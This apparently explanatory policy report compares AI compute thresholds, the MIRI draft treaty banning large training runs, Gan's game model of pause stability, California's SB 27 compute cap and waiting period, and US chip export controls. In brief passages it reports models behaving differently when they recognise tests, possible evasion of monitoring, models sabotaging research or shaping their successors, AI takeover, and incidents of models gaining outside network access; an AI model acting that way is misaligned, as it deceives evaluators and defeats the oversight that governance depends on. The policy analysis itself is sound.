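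Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators, whom both companies have agreed to accept, would test internal models before release. He also supports a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei had said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

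### Compute, loss and tests compared

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can be known | Before training, from the developer's plans | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Once there is a model to test, and most reliably after all training |
| How easily a company can distort it | With difficulty if someone can check its hardware records | Easily, and at little commercial cost | With more difficulty, because it must weaken its product or lie about the results |
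| What it leaves out | Better methods and data, and how the model is used | Reinforcement learning and how the model is used | Abilities nobody tests for, and tools added later |

Tests measure most directly what regulators want to know, but their results arrive last. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Pachocki expects this to become more common as loss falls. A company can forecast loss before a run, but only with private data from its earlier runs. A regulator would have to trust the forecast or examine that data.

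Compute is the only one of the three that an outsider can estimate from chips and running time before a model exists. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A small final training run may therefore depend on much more compute used elsewhere in the company.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many better methods save more compute in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. A developer with little compute would get much less from such a method, even if it knew exactly how the method worked.

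Nesov's estimates suggest that the strongest models still need large training runs. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since are about three times as efficient, a developer would need about 10^26 to match it today and more to match Fable 5.2. He guesses that Anthropic's delayed model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

The disclosure is therefore a stronger argument against setting the threshold at 10^26 than against counting operations. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations would cover every 2026 Claude model trained with at least that many. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, that threshold would be as outdated at the end of 2027 as 10^26 is now.

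## A draft international agreement that forbids large training runs

European and American laws let developers train models of any size. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The researchers want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until people know how to build such systems safely, which might take decades.

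The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### Four limits

The draft agreement sets a lower compute threshold for oversight and an upper one for prohibition, like Dalrymple's frontier and horizon tiers. It also sets separate limits on later training and on hardware.

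| Limit | Rule above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 operations of later training | Forbidden |
| 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | The chips must be in a monitored site |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized run in the other. The inspectors would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10^24.

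The limit on later training covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from running these models, but can stop large modifications, which need many chips.

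Developers could also use old models to train new ones, through distillation. Dalrymple's ancestry rule would count the compute used to train the old model, while the MIRI draft sets limits only on the new run. However, for runs above 10^22 operations, the list of approved methods also covers how a developer generates its data. Inspectors could therefore refuse a run of that size if it relies on distillation, but nobody would check smaller runs.

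### Why the ceiling is below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the proposed ceiling. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. It also says that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the way it was worried about, which makes a ban on much smaller runs look excessive.

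MIRI chose a low limit mainly out of caution. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and MIRI thought the leading models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. It accepts that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

A secondary reason is that better methods would make a run of 10^24 operations more powerful by the time the agreement took effect, which MIRI expected to be one or two years after publication. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 operations after two years would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 at the start. If it falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the later model would match one trained with 10^26. More than a year has passed since the draft appeared, so if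 Ho's guess is right, a ceiling of 10^24 already allows at least as much capability as 10^25 did then.

If the ceiling turned out to be too high, the technical body could immediately lower it for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower after that. The ceiling could also rise. According to MIRI, researchers can't use scaling laws to predict the abilities of future models while methods and data keep improving. If the agreement stopped most of that improvement, their predictions would become more reliable, and the coalition might find that somewhat larger runs were safe.

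Earlier treaties have set limits below what countries already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A ceiling on training would be milder in one respect, because people could keep using the models they already have.

### Gathering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

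The 16-chip limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, sixteen of them perform

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23

operations in a year, where the last factor is the number of seconds in a year. Reaching 10^24 would therefore take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and 50% of the rated speed. On those assumptions it would take two years.

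The limit on later training is easier to break. The same sixteen chips would reach 10^23 operations in six months by the slower calculation and in 73 days by the faster one. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore modify an openly released model more than the agreement permits, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

Inspectors at monitored sites would need to distinguish training a model from running one. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so replacing the cables with slower ones could prevent training while still allowing models to run. Inspectors could also use cameras and power measurements, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check the owner's account. If these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues estimate that controls built into the chips, which might eventually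 replace most inspections, need another two to five years of development.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The draft would require tracking each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site and halting production wherever tracking was impossible. The United States and China could also cap yearly production at enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses.

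### Why the draft restricts research

A ceiling on training compute doesn't stop capabilities from rising if researchers keep finding better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then after two years sixteen H100s could reach a capability in less than seven months that used to take them five years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. They also worry about very different approaches to AI that might need few chips, because limiting compute would do little to restrain such approaches.

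The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and of methods for training a model across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Enforcement would depend on monitoring the people who develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

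These measures would probably expose a large programme, since hundreds of specialists can't easily disappear from public work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The ceiling might also hinder such research, because researchers confined to small runs might never discover the value of methods that save compute mainly in large ones.

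### Higher ceilings in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU*, a paper by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) on enforcing such agreements, compares four proposals and lists the numbers in each. The proposals are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the plan for a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

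| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval or licence needed above | Clusters covered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |

The thousandfold spread comes largely from different aims. A ceiling of 10^27 was about twice the largest known training run in early 2025, Grok-3's, so it would have stopped further growth without banning models of the size that companies were already training. Those models would have needed licences. MIRI wants new models to stay behind the existing frontier, because it doesn't trust anyone to judge how much further it is safe to go. Anthropic's delayed model would soon exceed even the higher ceiling, if Nesov is right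 that training it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25, a figure familiar from existing regulation, only as an example of an initial ceiling. They put more weight on how to revise it. An expert panel would track the least compute needed to reach a given score on a broad set of tests, and lower the ceiling as that amount fell. The panel would use the tests to adjust the ceiling without relying on them to detect every danger.

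The MIRI draft starts with an agreement between the two leading powers. In Aguirre's example, from Keep the Future Human, the United States acts first. It asks companies that operate there or use American-made chips not to exceed 10^27 operations. It also urges other countries to follow, and could lift the pause if they refused.

A lower ceiling protects better against dangerous models but is harder to enforce, because a smaller hidden cluster is enough to exceed it. The table below assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% of the rated speed, as in the five-year calculation.

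| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually pick out a site with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The size at which sites become detectable is uncertain, because the estimate rests on a single public study, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners may also hide their sites.

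To enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to find clusters that satellites probably can't identify. They would have to use sales records, electricity data, informants and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that of about 20 million AI chips, around a million might have no traceable owner. Most of those are probably in legitimate use, but a thousand of them could complete a forbidden run in a month. MIRI concedes that its 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

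### How governments could lose control

In 2026 Barnett, also at MIRI, examined how such a ceiling could become unenforceable before governments decide they want one. Chips could spread too widely to trace, through smuggling or ordinary sales to many small buyers. Governments might stockpile chips in anticipation of a ban, or refuse inspectors access to military data centres. The number of untraced chips matters more than their share of the total, because a fixed number is enough for a forbidden run, however many other chips are inspected.

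Developers could also learn to train one large model across many small sites, each within the legal limit. States could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, but either would make the rules more intrusive. Better algorithms would create a similar problem by reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

The hardest case is a dangerous model that already exists. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may need only a handful to run. Anyone with access to the file containing its parameters can copy it, and a company has no known way to prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. If the developer had released the model publicly, a ceiling on new training would not stop people from using it.

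Barnett separates losses that governments could reverse from those they couldn't. A government that refuses inspections may change its mind, and engineers can repair a flawed monitoring system. But recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult, and nobody can withdraw a better algorithm once it is widely known. He therefore recommends measures that keep a later ban possible, such as making new chips report their location and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

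He finds no clear point of no return, which he takes as a reason to act early. That argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, since a lack of warning is consistent with both safety and danger. It is more convincing as support for his actual recommendations, which cost relatively little and would also help with export controls or safety rules.

### A pause while chips accumulate

Even if every country complied, a pause could become less stable as countries added more chips. The economist Li Gan studies this problem with two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that capability grows at the rate

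dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where F is capability, K is a country's total compute and x is the share it uses for research. The term φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better AI helps researchers. The square root means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress.

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. After one year, each country has four times as much compute and could resume research at twice the speed. After two years, it could resume at four times the speed.

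The follower also learns from the leader's existing work, closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. More chips don't speed up this learning. If the follower secretly resumed research on the first day of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries would be the same in all three cases, but after two years the leader would have less than half as long to discover the breach and respond as it would have had on the first day.

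Gan then asks when both countries would voluntarily keep the agreement. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly cheats gets 3.2 if it pulls ahead before the other can respond, and 1 if it is caught in time. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, the average payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, which is no better than complying.

Inspectors need a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within the time available to respond. As that time shrinks, they must work faster, which costs more. The agreement is worth 1.5 to each country, the difference between complying and racing, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys a system that would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, which gives it a 32% chance of finding one within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops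 to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

The date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
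| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

All the main inputs are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the payoffs, and the initial catch-up time of 12 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When he replaces the game's risks of catastrophe with the scenario's higher ones, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

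The 32% standard would also be too weak for MIRI's purpose. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they need inspections that catch nearly every attempt.

The trend in Gan's model is more reliable than the date it gives. If chips keep accumulating, a breach becomes more dangerous even if no country's models improve. A cap on chip production would slow this, and if total compute stopped growing, the time to respond in the model would stop shrinking. The MIRI draft allows such a cap but doesn't require one.

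### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably doubt that the United States and China would let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their missiles during the Cold War, and they propose starting with modest transparency measures. It is harder to answer Dalrymple's objection that China gains less from limits on both countries if it expects to make its own advanced chips soon.

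The agreement would also have to cover far more than those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, raises a diplomatic problem because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material, under which it accepts international inspections without having joined the treaty.

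Scher and colleagues disagree with those who would wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Their draft lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that Kaplan expects AI to make researchers more productive and wants to measure how much it speeds up their work. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably need some control over what the strongest existing models do, which is harder to verify than whether anyone is training a new one.

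A shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could help solve the safety problem, but Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to help. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the other country's programme still continues to completion, the chance after the pause is 79%.

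The agreement would give governments extensive powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, since a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give a handful of people unmatched power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is many decades away, people would accept certain harm from surveillance in exchange for protection they would not need until much later.

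A final difficulty is that a country that left the agreement would still have its chips. It could take over its monitored data centres and begin training at once, whereas rebuilding a chip industry that had been destroyed might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because people benefit from running current models, and they rely on other countries to respond quickly to a withdrawal. The permitted responses range from sanctions to, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Such an attack by one nuclear power on another could itself cause a catastrophe, and a government that doubts its rivals would attack has less reason to comply.

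## California's SB 27 and the cap on research compute

The MIRI draft would limit the size of a training run. SB 27, a California bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. A company could still train a model of any size if the run fitted within that share, but it would have to use the rest for other things, such as serving customers or safety research. The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. Becker has left both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

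### What the bill would require

Both limits would apply to any company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending figure includes compute and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but didn't name them.

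The cap would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that it would cover compute used for training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. They write for the AI Futures Project, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

The waiting period requirement would take effect on the same date. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The wait would run from the day the company last changed the model's parameters. During the wait, the company could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The company couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to significantly improve training methods. Further training would restart the wait, so a company would probably do its research with an older copy that it had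 stopped changing.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, and require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to reducing risks, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The office would also review the cap and the wait every quarter.

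Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute and what their models can do, with staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. If a company broke the rules, the attorney general could seek a court order and a fine for each day of each violation. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher, but the bill also leaves that percentage blank.

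### Measuring how a company uses its compute

A cap on research compute requires a way to distinguish research from a company's other uses of its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog about three weeks before Becker introduced the bill.

In this scheme, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Safety research that also improves capabilities counts as capability research. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

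Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an imaginary company before and after it shifts compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer requests that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

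Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the longer version on their website, suggests publishing these figures every two weeks. Each report would describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company had classed as something other than capability research.

They concede that this basic method couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could use chips that don't appear in its records, or label capability research as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further checks. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than a 15% cap allows.

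### How a cap might buy a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the research that improves them. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up longer-lasting controls. Lifland and colleagues say it is "quite optimistic" to expect SB 27 itself to cause a delay of about a year.

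The AI Futures Project forecasts such delays with its AI Futures Model, a set of equations for how research speeds up as AI does more of it. In a simplified version of the model, cutting research compute slows progress in two ways. The company can do less training, and it has fewer chips for the experiments and AI agents that would find better training methods. If the company divides its research compute by k, the time it needs to get from one level of capability to another increases by a factor of

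N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

where a measures how strongly research output depends on compute and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If improvements don't get harder, b is zero and N is k^a. If they get harder very quickly, better methods can't make up for the missing chips, and N approaches k.

The model's central estimate is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. By the same formula, a cut from 64% to 15%, a factor of 4.3, makes progress about three times slower. A milestone six months away would then take 18 months, a delay of a year.

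Six months is close to what the AI Futures Project expects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, gives May 2027 as his median date for an AI system that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and his co-authors' medians fall later that year. The same calculation gives a longer delay for someone who expects such a system much later.

This calculation holds total compute constant, but companies keep buying chips. The square-root rule from Gan's study of pauses gives a simple way to include that growth. Under this rule, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% divides the pace of progress by 2.1. If total compute doubles every six months, research compute and the pace of progress both return to their original levels after 12.6 months.

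The company would still be behind at that point, because without the cap its research would have sped up in the meantime. The table shows how much later a milestone arrives under the square-root rule, depending on how far away it was:

| Time to the milestone without a cap | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if compute doubles every year | Delay if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
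| 6 months | 5 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2 years | 10 months | 15 months | 26 months |

If total compute doubles every six months, the delay can't exceed 12.6 months, even if progress depends on compute more strongly than the square-root rule assumes. After 12.6 months, the capped company has as much research compute as it had when the cap began, along with everything it has learned since, so from then on it is at most 12.6 months behind where it would have been. Larsen and Dean's estimate is therefore near the upper limit at that rate of growth, and more plausible if growth in compute slows.

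To keep research compute constant, the Office of Emergency Services would have to halve the permitted share every six months, from 15% to 3.75% after a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on total research compute. That limit wouldn't loosen as companies bought more chips, but it would require rivals of different sizes to cut their research compute by different proportions.

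*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect another way, by linking growth in capability to growth in compute. It measures capability by task length, which is how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A fixed percentage cap reduces research compute once, after which growth resumes at its old rate. The resulting delay is again about a year, the time research compute needs to recover.

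These calculations all assume that a company uses 64% of its compute for research, which is an illustrative figure. If the share were 40%, a 15% cap would delay the company by at most 8.5 months. The delay could also be shorter because companies would drop their least useful experiments first and might buy more chips with extra income from customers. But AI agents that do research run on the same capped compute. Once they do most of the research, a cut also shrinks the research workforce, so the square-root rule may understate the slowdown.

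### What the waiting period adds

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a constant cap causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. They would prefer the delay to come later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. This is one reason they suggested a waiting period of perhaps nine months.

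A wait has more effect the more AI speeds up research. Suppose AI systems did most of the research and a company could produce a better model every month. With a nine-month wait, its researchers would have to work with a model nine generations old. If AI helped research only slightly, the same rule would barely slow the company. Lifland and colleagues think that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept a wait, since they would expect it to change little.

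The wait would also give customers access to a new model before its developer could use it to speed up research. Outsiders would have time to find faults in the model before it could sabotage research or influence the training of its successor.

### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues worry most about models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which a company could use for research without waiting. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match a nine-month-old model trained with 5.6 × 10^25. If the compute needed falls twentyfold a year, as Scher estimates, the new model would match a nine-month-old model trained with nearly 10^26.

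Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A new small model could therefore be about as useful for research as many of the older models that a company could use after a nine-month wait. It would probably still be weaker than the largest ones, if Nesov is right that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26. A shorter wait reduces what a company gains by switching to small models, but it also slows research less.

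The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, because it counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could fall below $1 billion and avoid the cap. Lifland and colleagues want Becker to remove or revise the exemption.

The bill measures compute in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If a company served its customers with 8-bit numbers, did its research with 16-bit numbers, and counted operations at the chips' rated speeds, it could use 26% of its chips for research but report a share of only 15%. Counting hours on each chip, as Larsen and Dean propose, would prevent this, although regulators would still have to decide how to compare different chips.

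Independent verification of the monthly reports wouldn't begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, according to Lifland and colleagues, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies. If a system better than human researchers is due in May 2027, a one-year delay would push it to May 2028, still five months before independent verification begins.

Fines might give companies some reason to report honestly in the meantime. Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who could be liable for a false report to want the company's staff to check the figures carefully. These checks would catch careless errors and dishonest employees, but they wouldn't help much if the executives themselves wanted to mislead the state.

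Large developers could also leave research to others. A start-up could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research without its work counting towards the developer's cap. The developer might then license the results or buy the start-up. Lifland and colleagues see this as a secondary concern, but it would matter more if AI agents could do most of the research, because a start-up would no longer need many skilled staff.

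In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), written before Becker introduced the bill, the policy writer Anton Leicht notes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with limits on how fast capabilities may rise. SB 27 would allow some of this through the powers of the Office of Emergency Services.

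### Doubts about the approach

Employees of the companies SB 27 is likely to cover have publicly taken different positions on it. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI welcomed both SB 27 and AB 1, the companion bill on safety testing. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, worries about SB 27's use of a share of compute as the measure but supports other parts of the bill. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he wouldn't have a year earlier, because he would have been too worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

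A week before Becker introduced the bill, David Sacks attacked a threshold of 10^25 operations. Yet Leicht says Sacks wants companies to put more compute into products and less into self-improvement, and notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested a similar shift for his own company. SB 27 would bring about this shift, but favouring it does not commit either man to supporting a law that imposes it. A company can reverse a voluntary shift as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

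Developers can also increase safety research without slowing capability research by taking the compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking compute from capability research. In the model, taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models.

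In Gan's main example, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research, which the Office of Emergency Services could do, might provide most of the benefit of a cap.

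The result depends on the limits Gan places on the regulator, who may delay each capability only until a fixed deadline and may take only a limited amount from customers. Supporters of SB 27 want time for new laws and international agreements as well as for research, so they would probably accept longer delays than his model allows. A 51% chance of catastrophe would also leave them with a strong reason to slow down.

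### Competitors the bill doesn't bind

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said competition keeps companies from adopting basic safety practices. White quotes him in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as saying that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". A shared cap would reduce that fear among the companies it covers, but it wouldn't restrain laboratories in China.

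In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that American companies led Chinese ones by four to eight months. They thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from distilling American models and using American methods. A cap would slow American research without stopping it, so the lead should last longer than a year. They also point out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. Faster progress by an American company might therefore speed up Chinese research too.

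Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, puts more weight on hardware. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15% of theirs for research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute.

The United States could also speed up again if China came close to catching up. Under SB 27, though, a state emergency agency would decide whether to relax the cap, and it is poorly placed to judge Chinese laboratories' progress. A federal law or an international agreement would be a better way to handle that decision. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is sponsoring the bill, told reporters he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act.

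### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026, SB 27 had only been introduced. The legislature begins its main work on 4 January 2027. Like AB 1, the bill normally has to wait 30 days before a committee can act on it, so the earliest date for committee action is 7 January. The cap is due to start in April, less than three months later, and a start that early would require a two-thirds vote. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would then have to sign the bill.

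Bonta's support gives the bill a better chance of passing than most. His office sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, and Focal News reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. The advocacy group Encode is also a sponsor.

State senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill that would go further and temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI, according to Focal News. Officials wouldn't have to calculate a company's research share to enforce a pause, but they would still have to decide which research counts as self-improvement.

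## Chip export controls on China since 2022

SB 27 would slow only the companies that California can regulate. The United States has already restricted which AI chips their Chinese rivals can buy since October 2022. These export controls are the largest real-world test of whether restricting hardware slows AI development. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers could still buy weaker chips, smuggle better ones, rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

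### Which chips China could buy

The first rules required a licence for any chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. This stopped ordinary sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast as the originals but exchange data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about data exchange, which brought those chips under the rules.

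Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Generating an answer requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. Training depends more on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore much better suited to running models than to training them.

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring export licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together they were about as fast as 220,000 H100s, which implies about 1.5 million H20s. The United States relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful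 AI chip ever approved for export to China.

| Nvidia chip | Speed compared with an H100 | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 32% | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 100% | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 32%, with slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 100%, with slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 15% | Licence needed since April 2025 |
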